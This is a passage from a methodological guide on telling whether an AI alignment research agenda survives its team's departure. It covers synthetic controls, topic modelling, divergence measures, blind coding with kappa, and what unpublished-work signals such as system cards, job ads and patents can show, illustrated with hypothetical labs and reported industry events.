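Suppose the record covers 12 quarters before Alder's team left, and the analyst compares the four quarters before a date with the four after it. Only five false dates leave room for both windows before the real departure. If the fall after the real date is larger than the fall after any of these, it ranks first out of six. Even if all six dates were equally likely to show the largest fall, the real date would rank first by chance one time in six. The windows also overlap, so the five false dates are less informative than five separate trials.

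The method needs a long and fairly stable record, so it does not work for an agenda that began a year before its team left. People who plan to resign may also stop starting projects months ahead, so the disruption can begin before they leave. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021), a guide to comparing a single case with a weighted group, recommends moving the start of the "after" period back to before any such early changes. For an alignment team, the analyst could start that period at the first reports of a dispute or the first resignation.

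Elm serves as a control because it is a similar agenda whose team stayed. A control of this kind should match the studied agenda in age, size and publishing habits, and its organization should have changed little in the same period. The analyst should decide beforehand whether to compare numbers of papers or growth rates, since the two can give different results. If Alder goes from four papers a year to six while Elm goes from ten to 15, Alder gains three fewer papers than Elm, but both grow by half. Growth rates are often the fairer comparison in a field that is expanding quickly, although when an agenda starts with only four papers, one paper more or less changes the rate a great deal.

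The departure must also not affect the comparison team, which is hard to guarantee. Birch might hire from Elm too, or Elm might take up mistake-finding because Alder had dropped it. The agendas most like Alder's are the most exposed to such effects. Abadie suggests either excluding affected cases or working out which way the effects distort the result. If Birch hired away half of Elm's team, Elm's output would fall as well, and the comparison would understate the departure's effect on Alder.

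When no single agenda is a good match, a weighted average of several, called a synthetic control, may be. Abadie describes a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's income per person. No one country resembled West Germany closely enough, so the researchers combined Austria (weight 0.42), the United States (0.22), Japan (0.16), Switzerland (0.11) and the Netherlands (0.09). Researchers choose weights that make the combination match the affected case before the event, and the weights must be non-negative and add up to one.

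Here is a small version with two comparison agendas, weighted equally:

| Papers on the agenda | Three years before | Two years before | One year before | Year after the departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Fir | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Average of Elm and Fir | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Alder | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The average matches Alder exactly for three years and then exceeds it by five papers. A perfect match over three years can easily be luck, especially if the analyst had many agendas to choose from. Abadie stresses that the method needs a long record before the event, comparison cases that did not experience it, and an effect that is large relative to the usual noise. The last condition is harder to meet with a small team's paper count, which can halve because two projects ran late, than with a country's income, which changes fairly smoothly from year to year.

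To judge whether a gap is unusual, the analyst repeats the exercise for each comparison agenda as if its team had left. The p-value is the share of agendas, including Alder, whose gap is at least as large as Alder's, after adjusting each gap for how closely the agenda matched its weighted average before the event. With nine comparison agendas, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes at least 19, and an analyst is unlikely to find that many with similar histories and no departures of their own.

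Two further checks are easier to carry out. For the German study, researchers repeated the analysis as if reunification had happened in 1980. The weighted average still followed West Germany closely through the 1980s, and the gap opened only around 1990. They also removed one comparison country at a time, and the estimated effect stayed negative each time. In the Alder example, dropping either agenda leaves a single comparison that does not match Alder's record, so the result depends on using both.

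The weights depend only on data from before the event, so an analyst can calculate them before knowing the outcome. An outside monitor could calculate and publish weights for several alignment agendas now. If the team behind one of those agendas later left, the monitor could not have chosen the comparison to suit the result.

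## Text analysis: whether later papers pursue the same problem under another name

Every before-and-after comparison depends on correctly identifying which papers belong to the agenda, and names are a poor guide. Suppose the researchers who moved to Birch start calling their work "critic training" instead of "mistake-finding". A search for the old term finds none of the papers they wrote after moving, so the agenda seems to have ended. If Alder meanwhile gives the name "mistake-finding" to a tool that screens customer complaints, the same search makes the agenda seem to be doing well there.

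A *relabeled agenda* is research that continues under a different name, or different research under the old name. Citations can reveal some relabeling, but only when authors cite the papers they build on. The alternative is to compare the papers' content, either by using a program to sort them by topic or by having people read them.

### Topic models that count words

A *topic model* is an algorithm that groups documents by the words or meanings they share. The classic one, *latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA), treats a topic as a list of words with probabilities and a document as a mixture of topics. In a collection of alignment papers, "reward", "policy" and "agent" might be the most likely words in one topic, and "neuron", "feature" and "circuit" in another.

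LDA assumes that authors choose each word by picking a topic at random according to the document's mixture, then picking a word at random according to that topic's probabilities. People don't write this way, but the assumption lets a program work backward from the words to the topics and mixtures that would best explain them. One abstract's mixture might be 60 percent reward learning, 30 percent interpretability and 10 percent something else.

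The analyst has to choose the number of topics in advance. The program ignores word order and has no information about what words mean, so it will connect "critic" with "mistake-finding" only if the two terms appear alongside similar words in many documents.

*Mapping Research Trajectories* (Schäfermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2022) used a related method, non-negative matrix factorization, partly because its topics are more stable than LDA's. The method starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each paper, where an entry is high if the word is frequent in that paper and rare elsewhere. It then approximates this table by multiplying two smaller ones, one of words by topics and one of topics by papers. No entry in the smaller tables can be negative, so each paper is a sum of topics, and each topic a sum of words.

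### Topic models that compare meanings

BERTopic, a newer program, groups texts by meaning. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, used it to sort 14,648 papers about the limitations of large language models. They worked in four steps:

1. **Embed.** A language model turned each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team embedded only the passages that described a limitation, with key phrases that GPT-4o wrote for each.
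2. **Reduce dimensions.** Clustering works poorly on very long lists, so a program called UMAP compressed each one while trying to keep similar papers close together. The team kept ten numbers per paper for a set drawn mostly from language-processing conferences, and five for papers from arXiv.
3. **Cluster.** A program called HDBSCAN looked for regions crowded with papers and made each region a topic. It treated papers in sparse regions as outliers. The team reassigned many of these to nearby topics, but about 14 percent of papers still had none.
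4. **Label.** BERTopic listed the words that were common in each cluster and rare in the others, and GPT-4o turned each list into a name.

Embeddings are better than word counts for finding renamed agendas, because they can place "critic training" and "mistake-finding" close together even if the abstracts share few words. But embeddings also reflect subject matter and phrasing, so two papers on medical data may look alike even though they address different problems. A team that starts something unusual at its new employer may also have too few papers to form a cluster, in which case its new agenda would not appear as a topic.

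### Fitting one model to both periods

If an analyst fits one topic model to papers from before the departure and another to papers from after it, the two sets of topics may not correspond. Mistake-finding might be a separate topic in the early model and part of "evaluation" in the later one, so the agenda would seem to vanish even though the research hadn't changed. The analyst would then have to match topics by eye and could easily see whatever continuity they expected.

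A single model puts all the papers on the same scale. Schäfermeier and colleagues fitted theirs to papers from 30 leading venues in machine learning and data mining, then applied it unchanged to the work of about 1,000 prominent researchers. This let them compare any author with any conference in any year, across about 352,000 papers.

To compare papers from before and after a departure, the analyst has to decide which papers to fit the model to. A model fitted only to the earlier papers has no topics for new subjects, so it forces later work into old categories and overstates continuity. A model fitted to all the papers can represent new subjects, but if the field has doubled in size, the later papers will largely determine the topics. Sampling equal numbers of papers from each period reduces this problem.

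To allow for publication delays, Schäfermeier and colleagues also based each author's position in a given year on an average of that year and the two before it. This is sensible for mapping careers but would distort a study of departures, because papers from before a move would affect the author's position for two years afterward and make a sharp break look gradual.

### Measuring how far a team's topics moved

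With one model for both periods, the analyst can combine a team's papers to get the share of each topic before and after the move. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how different these two mixtures are. The analyst first averages each topic's share across the two mixtures. Then, for each topic in a mixture, the analyst multiplies its share by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to the average share, and adds up the results. The average of the two mixtures' totals is the divergence in bits. It is 0 if the mixtures are identical and 1 if they have no topic in common.

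Suppose a team's topic shares were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before it moved and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 afterward:

| Topic | Before | After | Average | Before: share × log₂(share / average) | After: share × log₂(share / average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake-finding | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.075 | −0.069 |
| Interpretability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.058 | 0.083 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.014 |

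The average of 0.017 and 0.014 is about 0.016 bits, a very small change. If the team had instead gone from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the divergence would be about 0.29 bits.

Comparisons for small teams need a baseline, because chance alone produces some divergence. If a team wrote ten papers in each period and its interests did not change, the two samples would still differ by roughly 0.07 or 0.08 bits on average, so the 0.016 in the example is well within what chance would produce. To find the baseline for a real team, the analyst can pool its papers, randomly split them into "before" and "after" groups many times, and see how often the divergence is as large as the observed one.

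*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, published in May 2026, used this measure to study how much AI researchers change topics. It compared topic shares in adjacent periods for each of the 3,000 most prolific authors in each of five subfields, including computer vision and machine learning. The median was between 0.25 and 0.30 in every subfield, and the study concluded that authors generally keep to stable topics.

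If the figures are in bits, that conclusion is generous, because the team above, whose main topic shrank from 60 to 10 percent of its work, has a value of 0.29. But the study's definition does not give the base of the logarithm. Some software also returns the square root of the divergence, and if the study used such software, the true medians would be 0.06 to 0.09. Calculating a baseline for comparable alignment researchers is safer than borrowing this one.

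The study's topics are also very broad, since they are the subfield labels that the OpenAlex database attaches to papers, such as "Artificial Intelligence" or "Information Systems". The measure only detects changes between the categories the analyst gives it, so it would probably show no change if a researcher dropped mistake-finding to study deception.

### How the number of topics can create or hide continuity

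Suppose a team's ten papers before a move were all about finding mistakes in computer code, and its ten papers afterward were all about finding mistakes in summaries. A model with ten topics might put all 20 papers under "evaluating model output", giving a divergence of 0, which would suggest perfect continuity. A model with 100 topics might have separate topics for code and summaries, giving the maximum divergence of 1, which would suggest a complete break.

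Automatic methods can choose the number of topics. Schäfermeier and colleagues used a coherence score, which favors topics whose top words tend to occur together, and settled on 22 topics for all of machine learning. One had "policy", "reinforcement" and "agent" as its top words. Topics this broad are easy to interpret, but each would contain many research agendas.

For a single agenda, a better test is whether the model groups most of the seed papers together and separates them from papers on neighboring agendas. The analyst can tune the model on papers from before the departure, then freeze the settings before looking at later work. It is also worth running the analysis with, say, 20, 50 and 100 topics and reporting how much the answer changes.

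The choice of algorithm also matters. Kostikova and colleagues sorted their papers a second time with LLooM, in which a language model proposes topics and then checks whether each paper fits each one. LLooM could assign a paper to several topics and assigned 1.5 to 1.8 on average, whereas BERTopic assigned at most one.

LLooM and BERTopic found many of the same large topics, including reasoning, hallucination and security, but they agreed less about how research had changed between 2022 and early 2025. For eight arXiv topics that both methods found, the direction of the trend matched in six. Six of the eight had a statistically significant trend under at least one method, but only multimodality (models that handle images as well as text) had one under both. For example, LLooM showed a significant decline in research on bias and fairness, but BERTopic did not.

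Agreement was weaker for the conference papers, a much smaller set. Kostikova and colleagues write that the direction matched for four of six topics, but their results table shows only two.

In the arXiv data, LLooM found a topic on the difficulty of aligning models with human values, which grew to about 18 percent of the limitation papers by 2025. BERTopic found no such topic, presumably because it placed those papers in other clusters. An analyst using only BERTopic could not have reported any trend in alignment.

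Results can also vary between runs because UMAP involves randomness. Kostikova and colleagues note that broad patterns usually persist, but topic contents and trends may shift slightly. A claim that an agenda ended should hold up over repeated runs and under a second method.

### Following the vocabulary of people who move

Topic models analyze whole papers, but a few unusual words can reveal more. Aman developed a method that traces rare pairs of terms in scientists' abstracts to detect what they learned abroad and brought home.

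The idea came from an interview with a scientist who had learned a method in an American research group and later worked in a group in France. Two terms together were enough to identify the method. Aman searched for papers containing both and found that the American group had published first, followed by the scientist, and that the French colleagues began publishing on the method after working with the scientist.

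*Internationally mobile scientists as knowledge transmitters* (Aman, 2022) applied the same logic to German scientists who had worked abroad and returned. A term pair counted as transferred knowledge if a host colleague had used it, the visitor then took it up, and a German co-author started using it after the visitor came home. For a computer scientist who had spent two years at Carnegie Mellon University, the pairs included "autonomous" with "road" and "obstacles" with "vehicle". The scientist said the stay had involved robotics, safety certification and self-driving cars.

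To check the method, Aman emailed scientists with and without a detected transfer and asked what they had learned (Aman 2022, *Wissenstransfer durch international mobile Forschende*). Each group sent 28 replies. The term pairs largely matched what the scientists with a detected transfer described, and the journal article claims high precision. But only four of the 56 respondents said they had learned nothing, so at least 24 of the 28 scientists with no detected transfer had learned something. The method measures whether scientists passed on what they learned, and some of these may not have, but it probably still misses many transfers.

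An alignment analyst could look for rare pairs that the team used at Alder and that colleagues at Birch began to use only after the team arrived. This can show that the agenda has spread beyond the people who moved, even if the Birch papers never cite the seed papers. The method may also work when the agenda has been renamed, since researchers who change an agenda's title often keep its technical terms for datasets and procedures.

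The evidence is weaker in AI than in laboratory science, where a visitor may learn techniques that are hard to pick up from print. Anyone can read a preprint on the day it appears, and a rare term can become common within months. The pair therefore has to be rare when the new colleagues first use it. One of Aman's respondents said the better question was what the host group had learned from the visitor. Similarly, some of the vocabulary that people at Birch share with the newcomers from Alder will have started at Birch.

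### New names for old work, and old names for new work

People rename research for many reasons. A new employer may want a brand of its own, a funder may favor a fashionable term, or the researchers may decide that the old name was misleading. The analyst's task is to separate a change of name from a change of content:

| | Same research | Different research |
|---|---|---|
| **Same name** | The agenda continues, and a keyword search finds it | The agenda has ended, but a keyword search finds it |
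| **Different name** | The agenda continues, but a keyword search misses it | The agenda has ended, and a keyword search finds nothing |

Suppose the researchers at Birch, who have written about "mistake-finding", start writing about "critic training". The analyst can look for papers that use both terms, since authors introducing a new name often mention the old one. The analyst can also plot how often each term appears over time. If "mistake-finding" becomes less common in their papers as "critic training" becomes more common, they may have renamed the agenda, but a change of subject would produce the same pattern.

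To check whether the resemblance comes from the label, the analyst replaces both terms with the same neutral phrase, such as "the task", in every abstract, then computes new embeddings and measures how close the Birch papers are to the seed papers. Papers by unrelated teams from the same year provide the baseline, as with bibliographic coupling. If the Birch papers are still much closer to the seed papers than the baseline papers are, the resemblance does not come from the label.

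The opposite error is to treat different work as continuous because it shares a name. This is a particular danger in alignment, where the main terms mean different things to different authors. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed how language-processing papers define the desired behavior of AI systems. They began with 1,089 papers whose abstracts contained at least two keywords from a list that included "alignment", "value" and "feedback". They then used BERTopic to remove clusters that were clearly about other subjects, such as medical text, which left 790 papers. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and found that only 497 focused on alignment, so more than a third of the papers that passed both automatic filters were about something else.

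Of the 497, Dönmez and Falenska kept 281 that dealt with text and with the social side of alignment. The annotators labeled what each paper was trying to align a system toward. The most common label was "underspecified", for abstracts that did not make this clear. The annotators also reported that how papers used "values", "safety" and "fairness" varied widely. When Dönmez and Falenska ran a topic model on the same abstracts, its clusters mostly matched the hand-assigned labels. Mismatches often came from a missing key term or a shared keyword with several meanings.

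*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh) compares 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics and describes "value alignment" as an overloaded notion. Safety researchers often approach it by training a reward model, which scores a system's behavior so that the system can learn from the scores. Ethics researchers ask whose values a system should embody, and some reject the idea that conflicting values can be combined into a single target. "Interpretability" is similarly divided, with ethics papers studying whether a person can understand and act on an explanation of an automated decision, and safety papers more often studying the internal workings of a model. If a team left a company and its replacements published on value alignment in the other sense, a keyword search would wrongly show the same agenda continuing.

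The researchers used BERTopic only to explore the collection. For the analysis, they wrote a detailed list of risks and remedies and revised it over three rounds. One of them then read the titles and abstracts of all 3,555 papers and assigned up to three categories to each.

### Coding papers without their names

Since a small team's papers are few enough to read, the best test of relabeling is for people to code the content of each one without knowing who wrote it or what the authors call it. The coders answer four questions:

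- **Problem:** What does the paper try to solve?
- **Method:** What do the researchers do about it?
- **Data:** What models, texts or tasks do they use?
- **Success measure:** What result would count as progress?

The analyst writes the coding guide from the seed papers alone, before reading any later work, and includes examples of what does and does not match. Someone who will not do the coding then removes authors, employers, dates, acknowledgments and phrases like "our earlier work" from the texts, and replaces the agenda's old and new names with neutral wording. This person also removes product names, because the name of an unreleased company model can reveal where the authors work. The set should also include decoys, papers by unrelated teams on nearby subjects, so that coders cannot assume most of what they read is a continuation.

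At least two people then code the papers separately, in random order. The random order keeps a coder's growing familiarity with the material from favoring one period. Here is how the results might look if the seed papers train one model to find mistakes in another model's answers to coding questions, and measure the share of mistakes it finds:

| Later paper | Name its authors use | Problem | Method | Data | Success measure |
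|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch 1 | Critic training | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Alder 1 | Mistake-finding | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Alder 2 | Mistake-finding | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Cedar 1 | Error detection in radiology | Different | Same | Different | Same |

An agenda combines a problem with an approach, so a later paper must match on both problem and method to count as a continuation. Only the Birch paper does, although it no longer uses the old name. Alder's first paper works on the old problem with a new approach, and its second shares only the name with the old agenda. Cedar uses the old method to find errors made by doctors instead of AI models. The data and success measure help settle doubtful cases. An agenda can continue with new data, as Birch's has, but a new success measure often means that the researchers are now pursuing a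 different goal.

Analysts have to set the rule for what counts as a continuation before anyone sees the codes, because a looser rule can reverse the finding. If a match on the problem alone were enough, Alder's first paper would count too, and both companies would seem to be pursuing the agenda.

The report should state how often the coders agreed on each question. Simple percentages overstate reliability, because two people who guess will sometimes agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Suppose two coders judge whether each of 40 papers addresses the seed problem. They both answer yes for 12 and no for 20, and they disagree on the other eight, with each coder answering yes to four. They agree on 32 of 40, or 80 percent. Each answered yes for 16 papers, or 40 percent, so by chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52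 percent. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

Agreement between annotators usually starts low and improves with practice. Kostikova and colleagues had annotators rate how fully each paper discussed the limitations of language models, from 0 to 5. Kappa rose from 0.27 to 0.57 over further rounds, as the annotators discussed disagreements and clarified the guidelines. Weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less, rose from 0.62 to 0.75. Annotators should practice on papers that will not be in the final count, and the analyst should then report the agreement from their first independent pass through the real set.

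Discussion can also raise kappa without making the coding any better. In another part of *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, GPT-6 Luna scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. The researchers also scored 272 of the papers, and the kappa between them and the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The revised scores may well be more accurate, but the new kappas no longer measure agreement between independent judges.

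Blinding will not be perfect in a field this small, because coders may recognize a well-known paper from its experiments. After coding, each coder can guess where each paper's authors work. If the guesses are much better than chance, the analyst can recruit coders from a neighboring field or check whether the results change without the recognized papers. Language models are cheap extra coders, but they may have seen the original paper in training, so deleting the authors' names may not hide who wrote it.

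### Names of teams

Team names are no more reliable than names of agendas. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams, and that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, a much broader task than the technical research that "alignment" usually refers to. Anyone searching for organizational changes by that word could therefore mistake this for the end of a technical research team. The seven people also still worked at OpenAI, so only their later output could show whether they had dropped any line of research.

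When OpenAI merged its safety and research groups that July, the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. According to Stan, OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety, had been responsible for model alignment, rules used to reward models during training, and tests for dangerous capabilities, among other things. Each of these could continue, stop or change separately after the merger.

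The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July shows that whether a team still exists can depend on how "team" is defined. Constantin wrote that the work had been divided among existing teams and that no single team now had the whole picture. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

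Both accounts fit the same arrangement of people, so deciding which name is right would reveal little about the research. An analyst could learn more by using the four coding questions to compare the risk evaluations that OpenAI published before and after July, checking whether they cover the same dangers, use the same tests and apply the same standard for unacceptable risk. If the tests for biological risk continued unchanged but nobody weighed the different risks together any more, part of the agenda would have survived and part would have ended.

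## Unpublished work and evidence from outside the literature

Suppose that Alder publishes nothing on mistake-finding in the 18 months after the team leaves, so an analyst has no papers to count, trace or code. Alder may have dropped the agenda or may be continuing it internally. The lack of papers is stronger evidence that it dropped the agenda if the company usually publishes freely. Other records can sometimes show what its staff are doing.

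### Why alignment work stays unpublished

Safety research sometimes also makes a model more capable, so publishing it may help a company's competitors. Delaney and colleagues list this among several reasons companies hold work back. Results could also reach foreign governments and affect national security, and a paper on how a company protects its models can help people trying to get past the protection. Some research stays internal only because nobody wants to write the paper.

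These reasons apply to some subjects more than others. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay unpublished, because much of it concerns defenses against attack, and they saw relatively few problems with publishing interpretability research. Eighteen months without a robustness paper is therefore weak evidence that a team has stopped working on robustness, while the same gap in interpretability papers would be stronger evidence.

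They also considered whether reputation, regulation and the usefulness of products give companies reason to do each kind of research, published or not. All three favor training models on human feedback, which makes chatbots less likely to offend users or break rules on content, and much more helpful. *Debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, is mostly not ready to use, so they expected companies to put less effort into it.

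An agenda like human feedback can disappear from the literature because it succeeded. A company builds the technique into its training process, and the people who invented it spend their time maintaining it. Anthropic describes its alignment researchers as developing methods, environments and datasets for training Claude, its AI model, and much of that work could go into the product without being published. If papers on debate stop appearing, that agenda is more likely to have ended.

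This analysis of incentives consists of judgments made in 2024, and it deliberately leaves out the values of a company's staff and leaders, which can matter a great deal. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in the study, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that its particular values and history might be the reason. An agenda that depends on the convictions of a few people may end when they leave, whatever the commercial incentives.

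### What companies let their researchers publish

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts this and includes DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing research. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Such a policy could easily block alignment research, since much of it documents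 how models fail.

The evidence about OpenAI comes mainly from people who left or spoke anonymously. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

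A similar dispute followed in OpenAI's economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message that the team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The company replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The dispute did not concern alignment, but alignment research can also produce findings that embarrass the company.

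An Anthropic researcher wrote in an online discussion that the company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and sends difficult cases to a formal review.

Outsiders with special access also face limits on what they can publish. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to study how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on subjects including computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) publishes its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority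 of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

Although METR was not tracking alignment agendas, Anthropic's reason for the redactions would also apply to any alignment technique that improves its models. An outside evaluator could therefore learn that an agenda based on such a technique continues but be unable to publish the evidence.

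### What silence proves

A July 2026 preprint on 317 private AI companies, each worth more than $1 billion, found that more than half had never led a paper. The Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis co-wrote the preprint, and Celina Zhao described it in a Science article reprinted on the blog Roughly Daily. OpenAI employs roughly 4,500 people, but only eight had written five or more of the papers in the study. The researchers counted only papers with a company employee as first or last author, and left out blog posts and technical reports, so the figures understate what employees make public.

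An analyst needs three probabilities to estimate whether an agenda has stopped when no papers on it have appeared for 18 months. The first is the probability that the agenda continued, judged before looking for papers, for example 50 percent. The second is the probability that a team still pursuing the agenda would publish nothing in that time, here 40 percent. The third is the probability that nothing would appear if the agenda had stopped, here 95 percent, which allows a 5 percent chance of a late paper from before the departure.

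Now imagine 200 such agendas, of which 100 continued and 100 stopped. Forty of the continuing agendas would be silent, and so would 95 of the stopped ones. Of the 135 silent agendas, 40 are still active, or about 30 percent. The same result comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.2 / 0.675 ≈ 0.30

If the laboratory is secretive, a continuing team might publish nothing with probability 0.8. Then 80 of the continuing agendas produce no publications, and the estimate falls only to 80 / 175, or about 46 percent, so the analyst learns little from the lack of publications.

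Delays have a similar effect. Suppose that, without delays, a team's papers appear at random times but at a steady average rate, and the chance of none in 18 months is 0.4. The chance of none in 12 months is then 0.4^(12/18), or about 0.54. If the company holds every paper for six months, only work finished in the first 12 months can appear within the 18, so the chance of seeing no papers in the whole period rises to about 0.54.

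Noncompete agreements can delay work at the new employer even longer. DeepMind has kept some staff from joining rivals for months after they quit, and some senior researchers for a year on full pay, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). If a whole team had to wait a year, it would have only six months to publish.

| Situation | Chance that a continuing team publishes nothing in 18 months | Chance that the agenda continues, given silence |
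|---|---|---|
| Open laboratory | 0.40 | 30% |
| Six-month embargo on every paper | 0.54 | 36% |
| Team idle for the first year | 0.74 | 44% |
| Secretive laboratory | 0.80 | 46% |

These delays are approximate, because real papers cluster around conference deadlines. An embargo also lengthens publication lag, so more of the team's leftover papers would fall in the "after" period.

The estimate also depends on the starting figure. If the analyst begins at 80 percent, perhaps because Alder hired replacements straight away, 18 months of silence at an open laboratory lowers the estimate to 63 percent.

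Finding a paper is much stronger evidence than finding none. At the secretive laboratory, 20 of the 100 continuing agendas and five of the stopped ones would produce a paper, so finding one raises the estimated probability that an agenda is continuing from 50 to 80 percent, even before the analyst checks whether the paper reports leftover work.

To find the second number, the analyst can count how often 18 months went by without a paper on an agenda that the same company is known to have kept active. This will probably make the company look more open than it is, because the count leaves out agendas it never disclosed.

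### Company documents about models

A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. If Alder's latest card reports that a critic model checked the new system's answers, Alder still uses the mistake-finding method. The card will rarely show whether anybody is still improving the method, because a company can keep running a test for years after the people who designed it have left. A test can also disappear from the cards because newer models all pass it. Comparing successive cards is therefore more useful than reading one.

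A company controls most of what goes into its system card, even when an outsider contributes. For the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

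A *risk report* sets out a company's argument that the dangers from its models are acceptably low. Anthropic said when it released a pilot report that, for more capable future models, this argument would cover evidence on alignment and safeguards such as monitoring. Such a report can therefore show that a company relies on a line of research it no longer publishes on.

Public reports may be incomplete. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of its February 2026 report and gave METR a confidential supplement, which included an internal review and some results from internal monitoring. An agenda missing from the public report could have been in the cut passages or the supplement.

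### Records of hiring, code and credit

*Job advertisements* show what a company wants to do next. Suppose the secretive laboratory advertises for someone to train models that find mistakes in other models' answers. If 30 percent of its silent but active agendas and 5 percent of its stopped ones would produce such an advertisement, then 24 of the 80 active agendas and about five of the 95 stopped ones would have one. The estimated probability that the agenda is active rises from 46 to about 83 percent. The 30 and 5 percent figures are guesses, but the example shows how one specific advertisement can outweigh 18 months of silence. A vague advertisement for "alignment researchers" would barely change the estimate, and even a specific one doesn't prove that the company filled the post.

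*Staff records* show who still works at an organization, but not what they work on. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and engineering roles at ten companies. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has 29 authors, and 13 of them had left the company by August 2026. That count doesn't show whether the other 16 still work on AlphaFold. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors within the past year, to projects including its Gemini models, genomics and nuclear fusion. AlphaFold is not alignment research, but people who stay when an alignment team splits could be reassigned in the same way.

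*Code repositories* record each change with a date and an account name. If the researchers who moved to Birch keep updating the mistake-finding code they released at Alder, they are probably still using it. A dormant repository is weak evidence that they have stopped, because a company may continue the work in a private copy. Public code also helps outsiders take up an agenda. Anthropic's alignment blog, for instance, has a post on an open-source replication of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so that others could practice detecting the problem.

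*Patents* name inventors and give filing dates, but patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. If Alder had filed an application the day after the team left, it would have appeared just as the 18 months of silence ended. A missing patent means very little in AI. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher quoted in the Science article, says AI companies often gain little from disclosing technical advances, whereas drug companies can protect published discoveries with patents. Google patented parts of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but another researcher doubted that anybody pays Google for it.

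Acknowledgments can reveal contact between organizations that author lists miss. If a Birch paper thanks two people at Alder for comments on an experiment, those two evidently still follow the subject. This doesn't show that Alder assigns anyone to work on it, since people also thank friends, former colleagues and anonymous reviewers.

### Statements and interviews

An analyst who finds little in the documents can err by concluding that the work has ended, or by accepting whatever the company or a former employee says, since both have an interest in the answer. A good reputation for safety helps a company attract staff and customers, so the company has a reason to say that the work continues. Someone who resigned in protest has a reason to say that it stopped, and someone raising money for a start-up has a reason to say that it moved there.

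Former employees' statements also vary in precision. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he said that the company was disbanding his AGI Readiness team and distributing its staff among other teams (Fortune, 2024). Anyone can check this against the staff's later profiles and papers. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI for putting "shiny products" above safety (Milmo, 2024). That judgment about priorities may be right, but it doesn't establish which projects stopped.

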